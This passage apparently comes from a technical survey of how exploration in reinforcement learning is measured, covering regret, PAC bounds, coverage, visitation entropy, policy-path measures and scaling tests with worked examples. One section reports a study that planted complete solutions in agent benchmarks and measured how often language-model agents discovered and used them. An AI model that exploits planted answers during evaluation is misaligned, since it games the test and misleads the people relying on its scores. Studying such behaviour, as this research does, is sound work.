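- **Steps to threshold** is the amount of experience after which the score first reaches a chosen value. For a threshold of 0.5, A needs 1 million steps and B needs 4 million. For a threshold of 0.9, B still needs 4 million and A never gets there.
- **Area under the learning curve** adds up the scores over the whole of training.
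- **Cumulative regret** is the reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy.

Researchers test the agent at checkpoints t₁, t₂, … and obtain scores m₁, m₂, …. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the area, which joins neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines:

area = Σ ½(mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ)

With a budget of T million steps, A's area is 0.8(T − 1) and B's is T − 4. They are equal when T is 16.

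| Budget | Final return | Area (millions) | Average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million steps | A 0.8, B 1.0 | A 7.2, B 6.0 | A 0.72, B 0.60 | A 28,000, B 40,000 |
| 16 million steps | A 0.8, B 1.0 | A 12.0, B 12.0 | A 0.75, B 0.75 | A 40,000, B 40,000 |
| 20 million steps | A 0.8, B 1.0 | A 15.2, B 16.0 | A 0.76, B 0.80 | A 48,000, B 40,000 |

The average score is the area divided by the budget. *AltNet* (2025), a paper on agents that keep learning, reports the average because it is easier to read.

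The area under the learning curve and regret rank the same agent first at every budget in this example, because regret is the area under a perfect agent's curve minus the area under the actual one. The rankings can differ if researchers pause training to test the agent with exploration switched off. The area then measures how good the agent's policy is, while regret still includes the reward the agent lost by exploring. Calculating regret also requires knowing the best possible return, which is easy for a small maze but usually not for a video game.

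Steps to threshold depends heavily on the threshold. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it at 99 per cent of the best performance that any method reached on the task. If we compare A with B, the threshold is 0.99 and A never reaches it, but if we leave B out, it falls to 0.792 and A passes after 1 million steps. Runs that never reach the threshold must also be given a step count. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) records the whole budget for them, so with a threshold of 0.9, A would get 10 million steps in a 10-million-step experiment and 20 million in a 20-million-step one. That paper also reports area and final return, which make such cases easier to spot.

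An agent can also cross a low threshold through early luck. One agent in Patterson and colleagues' maze found the goal in under 200 steps, for a discounted return just below 0.2, but its next episode took so long that the return was practically zero. With a threshold of 0.1, this agent would have qualified as having learned the maze at its first attempt. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* reduces this problem by smoothing the curve before looking for the crossing.

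### Regret and sample complexity

Theorists want to know how much experience is enough to guarantee good behaviour in any task of a given size. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes regret and *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") error as two main conventions for comparing methods this way.

A PAC guarantee has a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In one version, the agent explores for K episodes and then returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's expected return must be within ε of the best possible. The *sample complexity* is the number of episodes, or steps, the agent needs to achieve this.

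Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, use another version, in which the agent is judged on every episode. Let Δₖ be the gap between the best possible expected return and that of the agent's policy in episode k. Then

- regret after T episodes = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T
- number of ε-mistakes = the number of episodes in which Δₖ > ε

A PAC guarantee in this version limits the number of ε-mistakes an agent makes, however long it runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. When ε is 0.25, A makes 10,000 mistakes and B makes 40,000. When ε is 0.1, B still makes 40,000, but A makes one in every episode forever.

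Regret is the total reward an agent loses through its mistakes. In the version of PAC learning where the agent returns a policy at the end, the reward it loses along the way doesn't count. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that agents designed for PAC guarantees can generally explore more aggressively than agents designed to minimize regret.

*Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives a small example of how much this can matter. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses between two actions. The better one leads to room 1 with probability 1 − p and to room 2 with probability p. The worse one always leads to room 2. The agent must learn the best action in each room.

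Suppose p is 0.01, the worse opening action scores 0.5 points less than the better one, and the two actions in room 2 differ by 0.1 points. Telling those two actions apart takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 visits. An agent that nearly always chooses the better opening action needs about 10,000 episodes to visit room 2 that many times. An agent that always chooses the worse one needs about 100 episodes but loses 50 points. An agent that plays the opening well reaches room 2 in only one episode in a hundred, so knowing the better action there adds at most 0.001 points per episode. Recovering the 50 points would therefore take at least 50,000 episodes.

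The deliberate detour therefore makes sense if we want the exact best policy as soon as possible, but is wasteful if the agent has to earn points while it learns. As p gets smaller, the low-regret agent can take arbitrarily longer to find the best policy. Much of this difference comes from requiring the exact best policy. If we accepted any policy within 0.01 points of the best, the agent could ignore room 2.

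Dann and colleagues prove that the two goals can conflict even in a much simpler problem. If two slot machines pay out with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that eventually stops trying the second makes only a limited number of mistakes. But if the second machine paid out with probability 0.7, the same agent might give up on it after an unlucky run and lose an average of 0.1 per play forever. To keep its expected regret from growing in proportion to the number of plays, the agent has to keep returning to the machine that looks worse, though less and less often. When that machine really is worse, every return counts as a mistake for a small enough ε, so the number of mistakes has no limit.

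Each guarantee also permits behaviour that a user might not accept. Dann and colleagues point out that an algorithm with optimal regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, if it did so rarely enough. A PAC algorithm can remain ε/2 short of the best return in every episode, and many such algorithms stop learning once they are within ε. Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee, *Uniform-PAC*, which limits the number of mistakes for every ε at once. With high probability, an algorithm that satisfies it converges to the best policy and has low regret.

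Researchers can also measure sample complexity in experiments. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define it as the smallest number of steps after which an algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. One can estimate it by running the algorithm several times and taking the median number of steps the runs need. Suppose the robot on the five-by-five grid moves at random until it reaches the far corner and then repeats that route. Each episode succeeds with probability 70/65,536, so the chance of at least one success passes one half after 649 episodes, or about 5,200 steps.

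The choice between these measures for an exploration benchmark should depend on the intended use. If an agent trains in a simulator, the points it loses there do no harm, so sample complexity is the natural measure. If it learns while treating patients or serving customers, regret is more relevant. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the RND bonus alone, for example, explored many rooms but would have high regret.

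### Unequal budgets in published tables

The comparison of A and B shows that which agent does better can depend on the training budget, and budgets in reinforcement learning vary widely. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) lists Atari experiments of 400,000, 4 million, 40 million, 100 million and 200 million frames. The shortest, called Atari 100k because it allows 100,000 agent steps, is just under two hours of play. Castro suspects that computing costs and some arbitrariness explain most of these choices, and recommends that researchers state how long an experiment is and how that length relates to their question.

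Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tests whether rankings from long experiments hold in short ones. The study compares learning algorithms, not exploration methods. Algorithms that predict the whole spread of possible returns, such as C51 and IQN, had been among the best at 200 million frames. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. On the 100k benchmark, C51's median score across games was 0.09 and IQN's was 0.05, while the dueling network, a simpler algorithm from 2016, reached 0.23. The result is less clear for average scores across games, which were 0.31 for C51 and 0.29 for the dueling network.

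Korkmaz explains the reversal with a known bound on regret for a simplified kind of learner. Ignoring constants and the horizon, regret after K episodes is about

d√K + √d · I · K

where d is the number of features the learner uses and I is the error that remains even with the best use of those features. A small model has a low d, so it loses less at first. Its larger I matters more and more as K grows, because the second term grows in proportion to K. A larger model learns more slowly but eventually overtakes it, much as B overtakes A.

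Published comparisons often have to combine results from experiments of very different lengths. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of exploration methods, collected scores on Montezuma's Revenge from the original papers. Here are eight of them:

| Exploration method | Training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 20 million | 100 |
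| PotER | 50 million | 6,439 |
| Randomized Prior Functions | 200 million | 2,500 |
| A2C+CoEX | 400 million | 6,635 |
| DTSIL | 3.2 billion | 22,616 |
| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 5.55 billion | 43,763 |
| Agent57 | 35 billion | 9,300 |
| Never Give Up (NGU) | 35 billion | 10,400 |

At the console's normal speed, 50 million frames take about ten days to play and 35 billion take more than 18 years. NGU scores about 60 per cent higher than PotER, but it trained on 700 times as many frames. PotER and A2C+CoEX have nearly the same score, although one used eight times as many frames as the other.

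In their survey, Hao and colleagues print the number of frames next to each score, and they criticise Go-Explore for needing billions of them. But they label this column "convergence time", which is misleading. Two other methods are listed with a convergence time of 200 million frames and a score of 0, so the number can be just the point at which the experiment ended. We also can't tell from a single score and training length what NGU would have scored after 50 million frames. For that we need the whole learning curve, or at least scores at several agreed points in training, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends reporting.

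### What the frame count leaves out

Two agents that used the same number of frames may have had different amounts of help. Go-Explore used 5.55 billion frames, but according to the survey, it would have needed over 70 billion if it had replayed its moves from the start of the game instead of loading saved states. The version with knowledge of the game used 5.2 billion frames and would have needed over 150 billion without saved states. The frame count also leaves out whatever people had to learn about the game before they could write that knowledge into the program.

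Tuning hyperparameters also uses experience. If Ali Taïga and colleagues ran each of their eight candidate values of β for the CTS pseudo-count once for 200 million frames, the search took 1.6 billion frames, none of which appear on the final learning curve. Tuning can also change which algorithm appears better. Castro recounts that SimPLe appeared to beat Rainbow on the Atari 100k benchmark until other researchers tuned Rainbow for the short budget and found it significantly stronger.

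Computing time should be measured separately from experience, because one method may do far more calculation per frame than another. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* lists running time relative to the unmodified algorithm as well as steps to threshold. Researchers may also run shorter tests of slower methods. Hou and colleagues stopped their own implementation of NGU on Montezuma's Revenge after 50 million steps because training took days. It had not scored any points by then. If each step covered four frames, that was less than 1 per cent of the 35 billion frames behind NGU's published score, so the result is weak evidence of what NGU can eventually do.

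### Before the first reward

For hard-exploration tasks, the most serious gap in all of these measures is that they don't capture progress made before the first reward. Until an agent finds a reward, its score is zero, whether it has searched twenty rooms or never left the first one. Two agents that find no reward within the budget therefore tie on final return, area under the learning curve, steps to threshold and regret.

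The length of this flat stretch also depends heavily on luck. The robot that moves at random on the grid needs 936 episodes on average to reach the corner, but one run in twenty gets there within 48 episodes and another in twenty needs more than 2,800. A single learning curve is therefore weak evidence of how well a method explores.

Some researchers remove the flat stretch at the start of the learning curve. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents that have 200 steps to find a target. It starts each agent's curve when its average episode length first falls below 180 steps, then trains the agent for another 6 million steps. This is sensible for studying what agents learn once they have begun to succeed, but a comparison of exploration methods also needs the period before that. If we shifted the curves of A and B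 in this way, B would be ahead from the start, and we would no longer see that A found its first reward 3 million steps earlier. Researchers should therefore report steps to first reward separately.

Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, train agents on exploration bonuses alone and plot the cumulative number of successes against the amount of training. The slope of this curve is the current success rate. Because the agents get no reward for succeeding, the curve shows how often exploration alone leads them to the goal. All the methods use the same underlying learner, DreamerV2, so only the bonus differs. The new bonus, CIG, has no settings of its own to tune, and the older bonuses keep the settings from their original papers. This avoids tuning CIG more than the older bonuses, but the older settings may not suit the new tasks.

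On MultiRoom, a grid world of connected rooms, CIG had about ten times as many successes by the end of training as Plan2Explore, an earlier method that uses the same prediction models. CIG's success rate was still rising while Plan2Explore's had levelled off, so here too the size of the advantage depends on how long the agents train. On another grid world, ObstructedMaze, a method called APT had about twice as many successes as CIG. For tasks such as a maze that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross, Joseph and colleagues plot coverage instead of successes, because coverage can show progress long before the agent finds any reward.

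## Measuring what an agent visits and how directly it learns

*Coverage* is the share of reachable states, or state-action pairs, that an agent has visited. It grows as the agent visits new ones, with or without a reward, so it can distinguish between two agents that have both scored zero. The room counts for Montezuma's Revenge are a rough measure of coverage. An RND agent that has found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms has covered 92 per cent of them.

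One brief visit counts as much toward coverage as a thousand long ones, so researchers who also want to know how an agent divided its time need other measures.

### Ten rooms and two agents

*Visitation entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over states. If p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

H is 0 when every visit went to the same state, and reaches its maximum, ln N, when the agent visited all N states equally often. Dividing H by ln N gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. *Worst-case coverage* is the share of visits that went to the least-visited state. It can't exceed 1/N.

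Suppose two agents explore a building with ten rooms. Agent A visits every room but spends 91 per cent of its time in one of them and 1 per cent in each of the others. Agent B divides its time equally among eight rooms and never enters the other two.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Share of time in the least-visited room | 1% | 0% |

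A's entropy is −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.50, and dividing by ln 10 gives 0.22. B's entropy is ln 8, and the same division gives 0.90. A has the same entropy as an agent that divides its time equally among about 1.6 rooms.

Which agent explored better depends on the purpose. If a prize might be in plain sight in any of the rooms, A will have seen it, but B may have missed it. Now suppose that an agent needs 50 steps inside a room to learn how it works. After 400 steps, B has learned how eight rooms work, while A has spent only four steps in each of its nine neglected rooms. But A will learn all ten after about 5,000 steps, and B never will. An agent that divided its time equally among all ten would need 500. In general, the number of steps needed to learn all the rooms is about 50 divided by the worst-case coverage.

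However, worst-case coverage is zero for every agent if even one room is unreachable, and it will be zero for almost any agent in a task with millions of states. It is mainly useful in small environments where the experimenter knows which states are reachable.

Entropy is easy to misread because it is logarithmic. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over 250 of 2,500 states has 10 per cent coverage but a normalised entropy of 0.71. Entropy also depends on which visits are counted together. If an agent spends each of ten episodes in a different room, its normalised entropy is 0 within each episode and 1 across all ten.

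### States that are too many to count

A robot's position and speed are continuous, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. The simplest solution is to divide each quantity into intervals and count grid cells instead of states. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 intervals per dimension in most of its continuous tasks, which gives 2,500 cells for two dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also had to decide which cells to include in the total. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, some combinations of position and speed are impossible. They counted these cells anyway, so even a perfect explorer would score below 100 per cent. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft can fly upward without limit, they set the top of the grid at a height of 10. These choices affect all agents on a task alike, but they make it hard to compare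 coverage across tasks.

Grids fail when the state has many dimensions. The full state of LunarLander has six continuous coordinates and two binary ones. At 50 intervals each, the continuous coordinates alone make 15.6 billion cells. If an agent makes a million visits, each to a different cell, its coverage is 0.006 per cent and its normalised entropy is 0.59, wherever those cells are. The entropy then depends only on the number of cells visited, so it gives no information beyond coverage. A much coarser grid puts states that are far apart into the same cell.

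*Hashing* replaces the grid with a short code for each state. For example, a program can compute 16 randomly weighted sums of a state's features and record only whether each sum is positive. That gives at most 65,536 codes to count, and similar states often share one. But unrelated states can also share a code, and a small change in a state can change its code. Joseph and colleagues note that exploration bonuses that match states by hashing or binning work less well in continuous control, because states rarely fall into the same bin twice.

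Another approach is to count the earlier visits within a fixed radius of a state. Yang and colleagues' exploration method does this to judge how new a state is, after rescaling the coordinates so that one radius suits them all. Halving the radius shrinks the neighbourhood by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 256 in eight. If the radius is too small, nearly every state has no neighbours and looks equally new. In the eight-dimensional version of LunarLander, only the largest radius they tried worked adequately.

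To compare agents on that version, they used a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, which needs neither cells nor a fixed radius. For each of n visits, the program finds the distance ρᵢ to the k-th nearest other visit, with k = 10 in their experiments. In d dimensions, the estimate is

H = (d/n) Σ ln ρᵢ + a constant that depends on n, k and d

The nearest-neighbour estimate is higher when visits are farther apart. If every distance doubles, it rises by d ln 2, or about 4.2 in six dimensions. Yang and colleagues illustrate its advantage over a grid with two sets of visits that occupy the same nine cells equally often. One set is spread out within each cell, and the other forms a tight clump in each. The grid-based entropy is ln 9 for both, while the nearest-neighbour estimate is −7.4 for the spread-out set and −10.7 for the clumped one. The estimate can be negative, depends on the units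 of measurement and has no natural maximum, so it can rank agents on one task but should not be averaged with normalised entropies.

### What counts as a different state

The experimenter has to choose which features distinguish one state from another, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each of the ten rooms has a light switch. Agent C walks through all ten rooms without touching a switch. Agent D stays in five rooms but visits each one with every combination of those rooms' five switches. If only the room counts, C has covered 100 per cent and D 50 per cent. If the positions of all ten switches count too, there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 states, of which C has visited 10 and D 160.

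The tasks in Joseph and colleagues' experiments show how differently researchers define coverage even within one study:

- in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, it is the share of maze cells that the robot's body has reached, whatever its legs were doing;
- in Puzzle 3×3, where a robot arm presses nine buttons and each press also switches the neighbouring buttons, it is the share of the 512 on-off patterns that have appeared;
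- in Cube-Triple, it depends on the positions of three cubes and not on the position of the arm that moves them;
- in Scene, it is the share of a fixed list of achievements, such as opening a drawer or unlocking a button.

These definitions contain human knowledge about what is interesting in each task. Go-Explore's hand-made cells did too, but its search used that knowledge to decide where to go. Here the knowledge is used only for measurement and the agent sees only the screen, so the knowledge is much less of a problem, although the coverage figures still depend on it.

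The features can also explain why an agent that seeks variety has low coverage. APT, one of the older methods in the comparison, gives a bonus for states that are far from their nearest neighbours, which approximates maximising entropy. It measures distance in the features of a learned model. In AntMaze, APT's coverage stalled early and the robot never got beyond the first part of the maze. One possible reason is that a robot with eight joints can produce many different postures without going anywhere, and these postures may be as far apart in the learned features as different places are.

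Features that include noise cause a worse problem. Joseph and colleagues made versions of their tasks in which the agent can trigger random colour changes, for example by performing an otherwise useless "drop" action. If colours counted as part of the state, the agent could increase its coverage forever by standing still and repeating this action.

Coverage also doesn't measure how many actions the agent took to reach it. In Puzzle 3×3, APT reached similar coverage to CIG, the new method of Joseph and colleagues, but made about ten times as many button presses. Many of those presses led back to patterns it had already seen. If pressing a button wears out a real robot, the number of presses per new pattern matters as much as the final coverage.

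### Full coverage with uneven visits

SUN, the method of Yang and colleagues, explores by repeatedly choosing a goal from among the states it has already seen and trying to get there. It gives each candidate goal g the score

score(g) = V(s, g) / n(g)

where n(g) is the number of visits to g, and V(s, g) estimates how easily the agent can get there from its current state s. If g is certain to be reached in t steps, V is γᵗ. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away with five visits scores 0.18, and a state a hundred steps away with one visit scores 0.37, so the agent heads for the distant one. A state that the agent can't reach scores zero however new it is.

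The comparison included random action and two other goal-choosing methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, which judge novelty by how much several value estimates disagree. Every method ran with 20 random seeds and without task rewards. The table gives results for two grid worlds and two continuous tasks. Each number is an average over all of training, so an agent that reaches full coverage sooner scores higher.

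| Task | Measure | SUN | AdaGoal | DISCOVER | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreeRoom | coverage | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| ThreeRoom | entropy | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| FourRoomStuck | coverage | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| FourRoomStuck | entropy | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.915 |
| Mountain Car | coverage | 0.645 | 0.481 | 0.366 | 0.129 |
| Mountain Car | entropy | 0.856 | 0.740 | 0.672 | 0.614 |
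| Pendulum | coverage | 0.827 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Pendulum | entropy | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.947 |

In the grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, including random action, so the methods can be ranked by the entropy of their visits but not by coverage. FourRoomStuck has a room that the agent can enter by accident and never leave. AdaGoal and DISCOVER choose one goal at the start of an episode, so a trapped agent keeps pursuing a goal it can no longer reach. SUN chooses a new goal when the old one starts to look less reachable, and it spread its visits more evenly.

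SUN has less of an advantage in ThreeRoom, where random action has almost the same entropy. The three rooms are not connected and only 5 per cent of episodes start in the third, so no method can make the visits fully even. Random action also does well when all the states are close by. In Mountain Car, where the agent has to build up momentum to reach new states, random action covered far less than SUN.

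The Pendulum results show a weakness of entropy as a measure of exploration. To swing the pendulum high, the agent has to pass repeatedly through low positions. SUN reached more of the rare states than any other method in the table, but each trip added many visits to common ones, and its entropy fell below that of random action. The same thing could happen in any task where the interesting places lie at the end of a long corridor, because every trip to the end adds visits to the corridor. An agent that never gets there can therefore have higher entropy than one that goes often.

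Yang and colleagues therefore have good reason to report both measures. SUN came first on both across 13 tasks. Its typical coverage was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for AdaGoal, 0.74 for DISCOVER and 0.40 for random action. Its developers designed it to spread visits over the same features the measures use, which gives it an advantage over methods with other aims.

### High entropy without success

Joseph and colleagues studied whether spreading visits evenly helps an agent with a task. They used three kinds of MiniGrid task, in which reward-free agents have to do things like find a key and unlock a door. They counted successes and measured the entropy of the agent's visits to grid cells within each episode, averaged over the last tenth of training.

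The methods they compared look for different things. APT seeks out states unlike the others in its experience. E3B, another older method, pays for states that are new within the current episode and starts afresh in the next. Plan2Explore trains five networks to predict what will happen next and pays the agent for going where their predictions disagree, because that is where it has something to learn. CIG, short for conditional information gain, uses the same five networks but also considers the rest of the planned route:

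bonus = ln(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps on the route already account for. Plan2Explore can give a plan the bonus ten times for returning to the same high-disagreement junction ten times. CIG gives little for the later visits, so a plan scores higher if it visits several different places with high disagreement.

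E3B and APT had the highest entropy overall, but this rarely led to success. E3B had the highest or nearly the highest entropy in five of the six tasks and was among the least successful methods in all of them. High entropy did help APT in one task, the version of ObstructedMaze without random colours, where it beat CIG. There the agent has to reach many scattered objects, so visiting everything evenly is a good strategy. With random colours added, APT still had the highest entropy but almost never succeeded. CIG had lower entropy than APT and E3B in every task and only slightly higher entropy than Plan2Explore, yet it succeeded much more often than Plan2Explore.

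Joseph and colleagues conclude that, in these tasks, going where the model is uncertain matters more than going everywhere. Another experiment supports this, since coverage in AntMaze grew more slowly when they removed the overlap term from CIG. But the entropy comparison involves only six methods with five runs each, and the methods differ in many ways besides entropy.

The choice of features may also explain part of the result. The entropy calculation uses the agent's position but leaves out whether it is carrying a key or has opened a door. An agent that wanders evenly through every room it can enter can therefore have higher entropy than one that goes straight to the key and spends its time at the locked door. If the calculation included keys and doors, the more successful agents would probably score higher. A more direct approach is to test whether an agent can learn new tasks from the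 experience gathered during exploration.

### Solutions that language-model agents find and don't use

Under coverage measures, an agent gets full credit for reaching a useful state, even if it then does nothing with it. This matters for language-model agents, which explore by reading files and running commands. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how often such agents use what they find. They planted complete solutions in three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; SWE-Bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software problems; and AppWorld, which simulates everyday tasks in apps such as email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

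The experimenters counted a discovery when the file name or the description appeared in the output the agent received. They counted a use when the agent ran any command that mentioned the solution, so even opening the file counted. The first two columns of figures cover three models, and the last two give the success rate of one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Benchmark | Runs with a discovery | Runs with a use | Success without planted solution | Success with planted solution |
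|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

In AppWorld, one command would have shown gpt-oss-120b the complete solution to each task. The model saw the command's description in 97.5 per cent of runs but used the command in only 0.5 per cent, and its success rate hardly improved. A coverage measure would have shown nearly perfect exploration.

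The agents don't seem to have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating or a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' written reasoning after each discovery that they didn't follow up. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and usually the agents didn't mention the solution at all. Written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences an agent, but two other results also count against deliberate avoidance. When the experimenters put the solution directly into the instructions, the agents used it and solved many more tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18 per cent of its discoveries at the lowest reasoning setting and 46 per cent at the highest.

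A higher success rate doesn't always mean that agents make more use of what they discover. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool raised their success rate but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing immediately instead of looking around. Agents instructed to explore first succeeded more often on all three benchmarks, even when no solution had been planted.

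A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2 per cent of them on the first attempt, compared with 34.5 per cent for the same model trained on a broader range of tasks. When each had ten attempts, the narrowly trained model solved 65.8 per cent and the broadly trained one 69.0 per cent. The narrowly trained model also used the planted solution less often. It had apparently learned one good approach and tried fewer others.

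All the models in this study date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to the much stronger agents of late 2026. The method is still useful because it separates two failures that look the same in a final score. An agent that never found the solution needs to explore more, and one that found it but ignored it needs to attend more to what it sees.

### The path from the first policy to the best one

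All of these measures describe where an agent goes. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, measure how its policy changes during learning. They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, the distribution of visits to state-action pairs that the policy would produce:

v(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The factor γᵗ gives earlier steps more weight, and 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. As the agent learns, its policy changes, and so does the distribution.

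They use the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total transport needed to turn one distribution into another, to measure how far the distribution of visits moves. Suppose several rooms lie in a row and we ignore actions. One policy keeps the agent in room 1, and another divides its time equally between rooms 1 and 3. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving half of the visits by two rooms, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

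Let v₀ be the distribution for the first policy, v₁ for the policy after one update, and so on up to the optimal policy v_N. Writing W for the distance, Nkhumise and colleagues define two measures:

- **Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL)** = [W(v₀, v₁) + W(v₁, v₂) + … + W(v_N₋₁, v_N)] / W(v₀, v_N)
- **Optimal Movement Ratio (OMR)** = total length of the moves that end closer to the optimal policy / total length of all moves

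An ESL of 1 means the agent went straight to the optimal policy, and higher values mean a longer detour. An OMR of 1 means every move brought the agent's policy closer to the optimum. Suppose the policy moves 2 units toward the optimum, 1 unit away and 2 units toward it again, along a straight line. It has travelled 5 units to get 3 units from its starting point, so the ESL is 5/3. Four of the 5 units were in the right direction, so the OMR is 4/5.

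If rewards change only gradually between similar states and actions, regret can't exceed a constant times the sum of the distances between each policy and the optimal one. Low regret doesn't imply small distances, however, because a policy can be far from the chosen optimum and still earn just as much. On a five-by-five grid, for example, 70 shortest routes connect opposite corners. An agent that switches between two of them loses no reward, but the switch lengthens the path its policies trace during learning and so raises its ESL.

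Nkhumise and colleagues tested seven algorithms 40 times each on a grid of this size with informative rewards throughout. Three were versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values. Two others, DQN and SAC, use neural networks. The last two, PSRL and UCRL2, have theoretical guarantees and track their uncertainty about the environment.

| Algorithm | ESL | OMR | Updates to reach the optimum | Successful runs |
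|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, always random action | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 | 100% |
| Q-learning, random action fading out | 8.1 | 0.61 | 389 | 100% |
| SAC | 9.3 | 0.58 | 1,480 | 100% |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 226 | 98% |
| Q-learning, no random action | 15.5 | 0.53 | 176 | 84% |
| PSRL | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 | 100% |
| UCRL2 | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 | 100% |

The agent that acted entirely at random ranks as the most efficient learner by ESL, although PSRL needed only about a twentieth as many updates. That is because ESL measures the path of the policy the agent has learned so far, not the actions it takes to gather experience. The random agent's learned policy may stay the same for a long time while it explores, and the path gets no longer during that time. UCRL2, which tried many different policies to learn about the environment, has the worst ESL, yet it visited the grid's states more evenly than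 the other algorithms.

A low ESL shows that the policy took a direct path during learning. The agent may have explored well, or its policy may have rarely changed, so Nkhumise and colleagues' reading of a low ESL as a sign of efficient exploration is misleading. The number of updates also doesn't measure experience, since some algorithms update after every step and others only after whole episodes. A fair comparison would also need the number of steps.

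The ranking of the algorithms depended on the task. With sparse rewards, SAC had the lowest ESL at 28, compared with 73 for both PSRL and UCRL2 and 137 for DQN. When the robot sometimes slipped sideways instead of moving in the chosen direction, PSRL had the lowest at 55, while SAC and DQN were both near 450. Results varied widely between runs. In the sparse-reward task, for example, DQN's standard deviation of 154 was greater than its average.

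On a continuous version of Mountain Car, SAC had an ESL of 1,619 and DDPG, a similar algorithm, had 1,881, averaged over five runs. The OMR was about 0.5 for both, as one would expect from movement with no direction. Measuring the OMR at different stages of training was more informative, because it stayed near 0.5 for most of the time and rose sharply toward the end, earlier for SAC. Some of the apparent wandering may come from the measurement. The experimenters estimate each distribution from a limited number of episodes, and two samples from the same policy will rarely be identical. Over more than 20,000 updates, these small differences can add up to a long path. Nkhumise and colleagues' bound on the total error grows in proportion to the number of updates and shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes per policy.

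The most serious limitation is that both measures assume that the final policy is optimal. If the agent in the example had stopped after its first move, it would have travelled 2 units and ended 2 units from its starting point. Measured against that last policy, its ESL and OMR would both be a perfect 1, even though it had gone only two thirds of the way. Nkhumise and colleagues prove that the relative error in ESL is at most twice the remaining distance to the optimum divided by the distance between the first and last policies. If those distances are 1 and 10, the ESL is at most 20 per cent too low. But using this bound requires knowing the distance to the optimum, which is usually unknown in a hard-exploration task. The assumption often fails even on the small grid with slipping, where DQN succeeded in only 24 per cent of runs and UCRL2 in 32 per cent.

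The theory also requires policies to depend only on the current state. An agent that remembers where it has been, or a language-model agent that keeps notes, may act differently each time it returns to the same state, so its behaviour doesn't correspond to a single point on the path.

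## Testing exploration as tasks grow larger, longer and noisier

A test on one task at one size gives a pass or fail result. One agent might need about 2ᴺ episodes to solve a task of size N, while another might need about N³.

| Size N | 2ᴺ episodes | N³ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 2,744 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8,000 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 125,000 |

With a limit of 10,000 episodes, both agents solve size 10 and neither solves size 50, so they would get the same result in a test at either size. Only the cubic agent solves sizes 14 and 20. Testing a range of sizes produces a *scaling curve*, which plots the experience an agent needs against task size. Going from size 20 to size 22 multiplies the episodes needed by 4 for the exponential agent and by 1.33 for the cubic agent.

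### Deep Sea

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, published a collection of small experiments called bsuite, many of which vary a single property of a task. Its best-known exploration test is Deep Sea, which works as follows:

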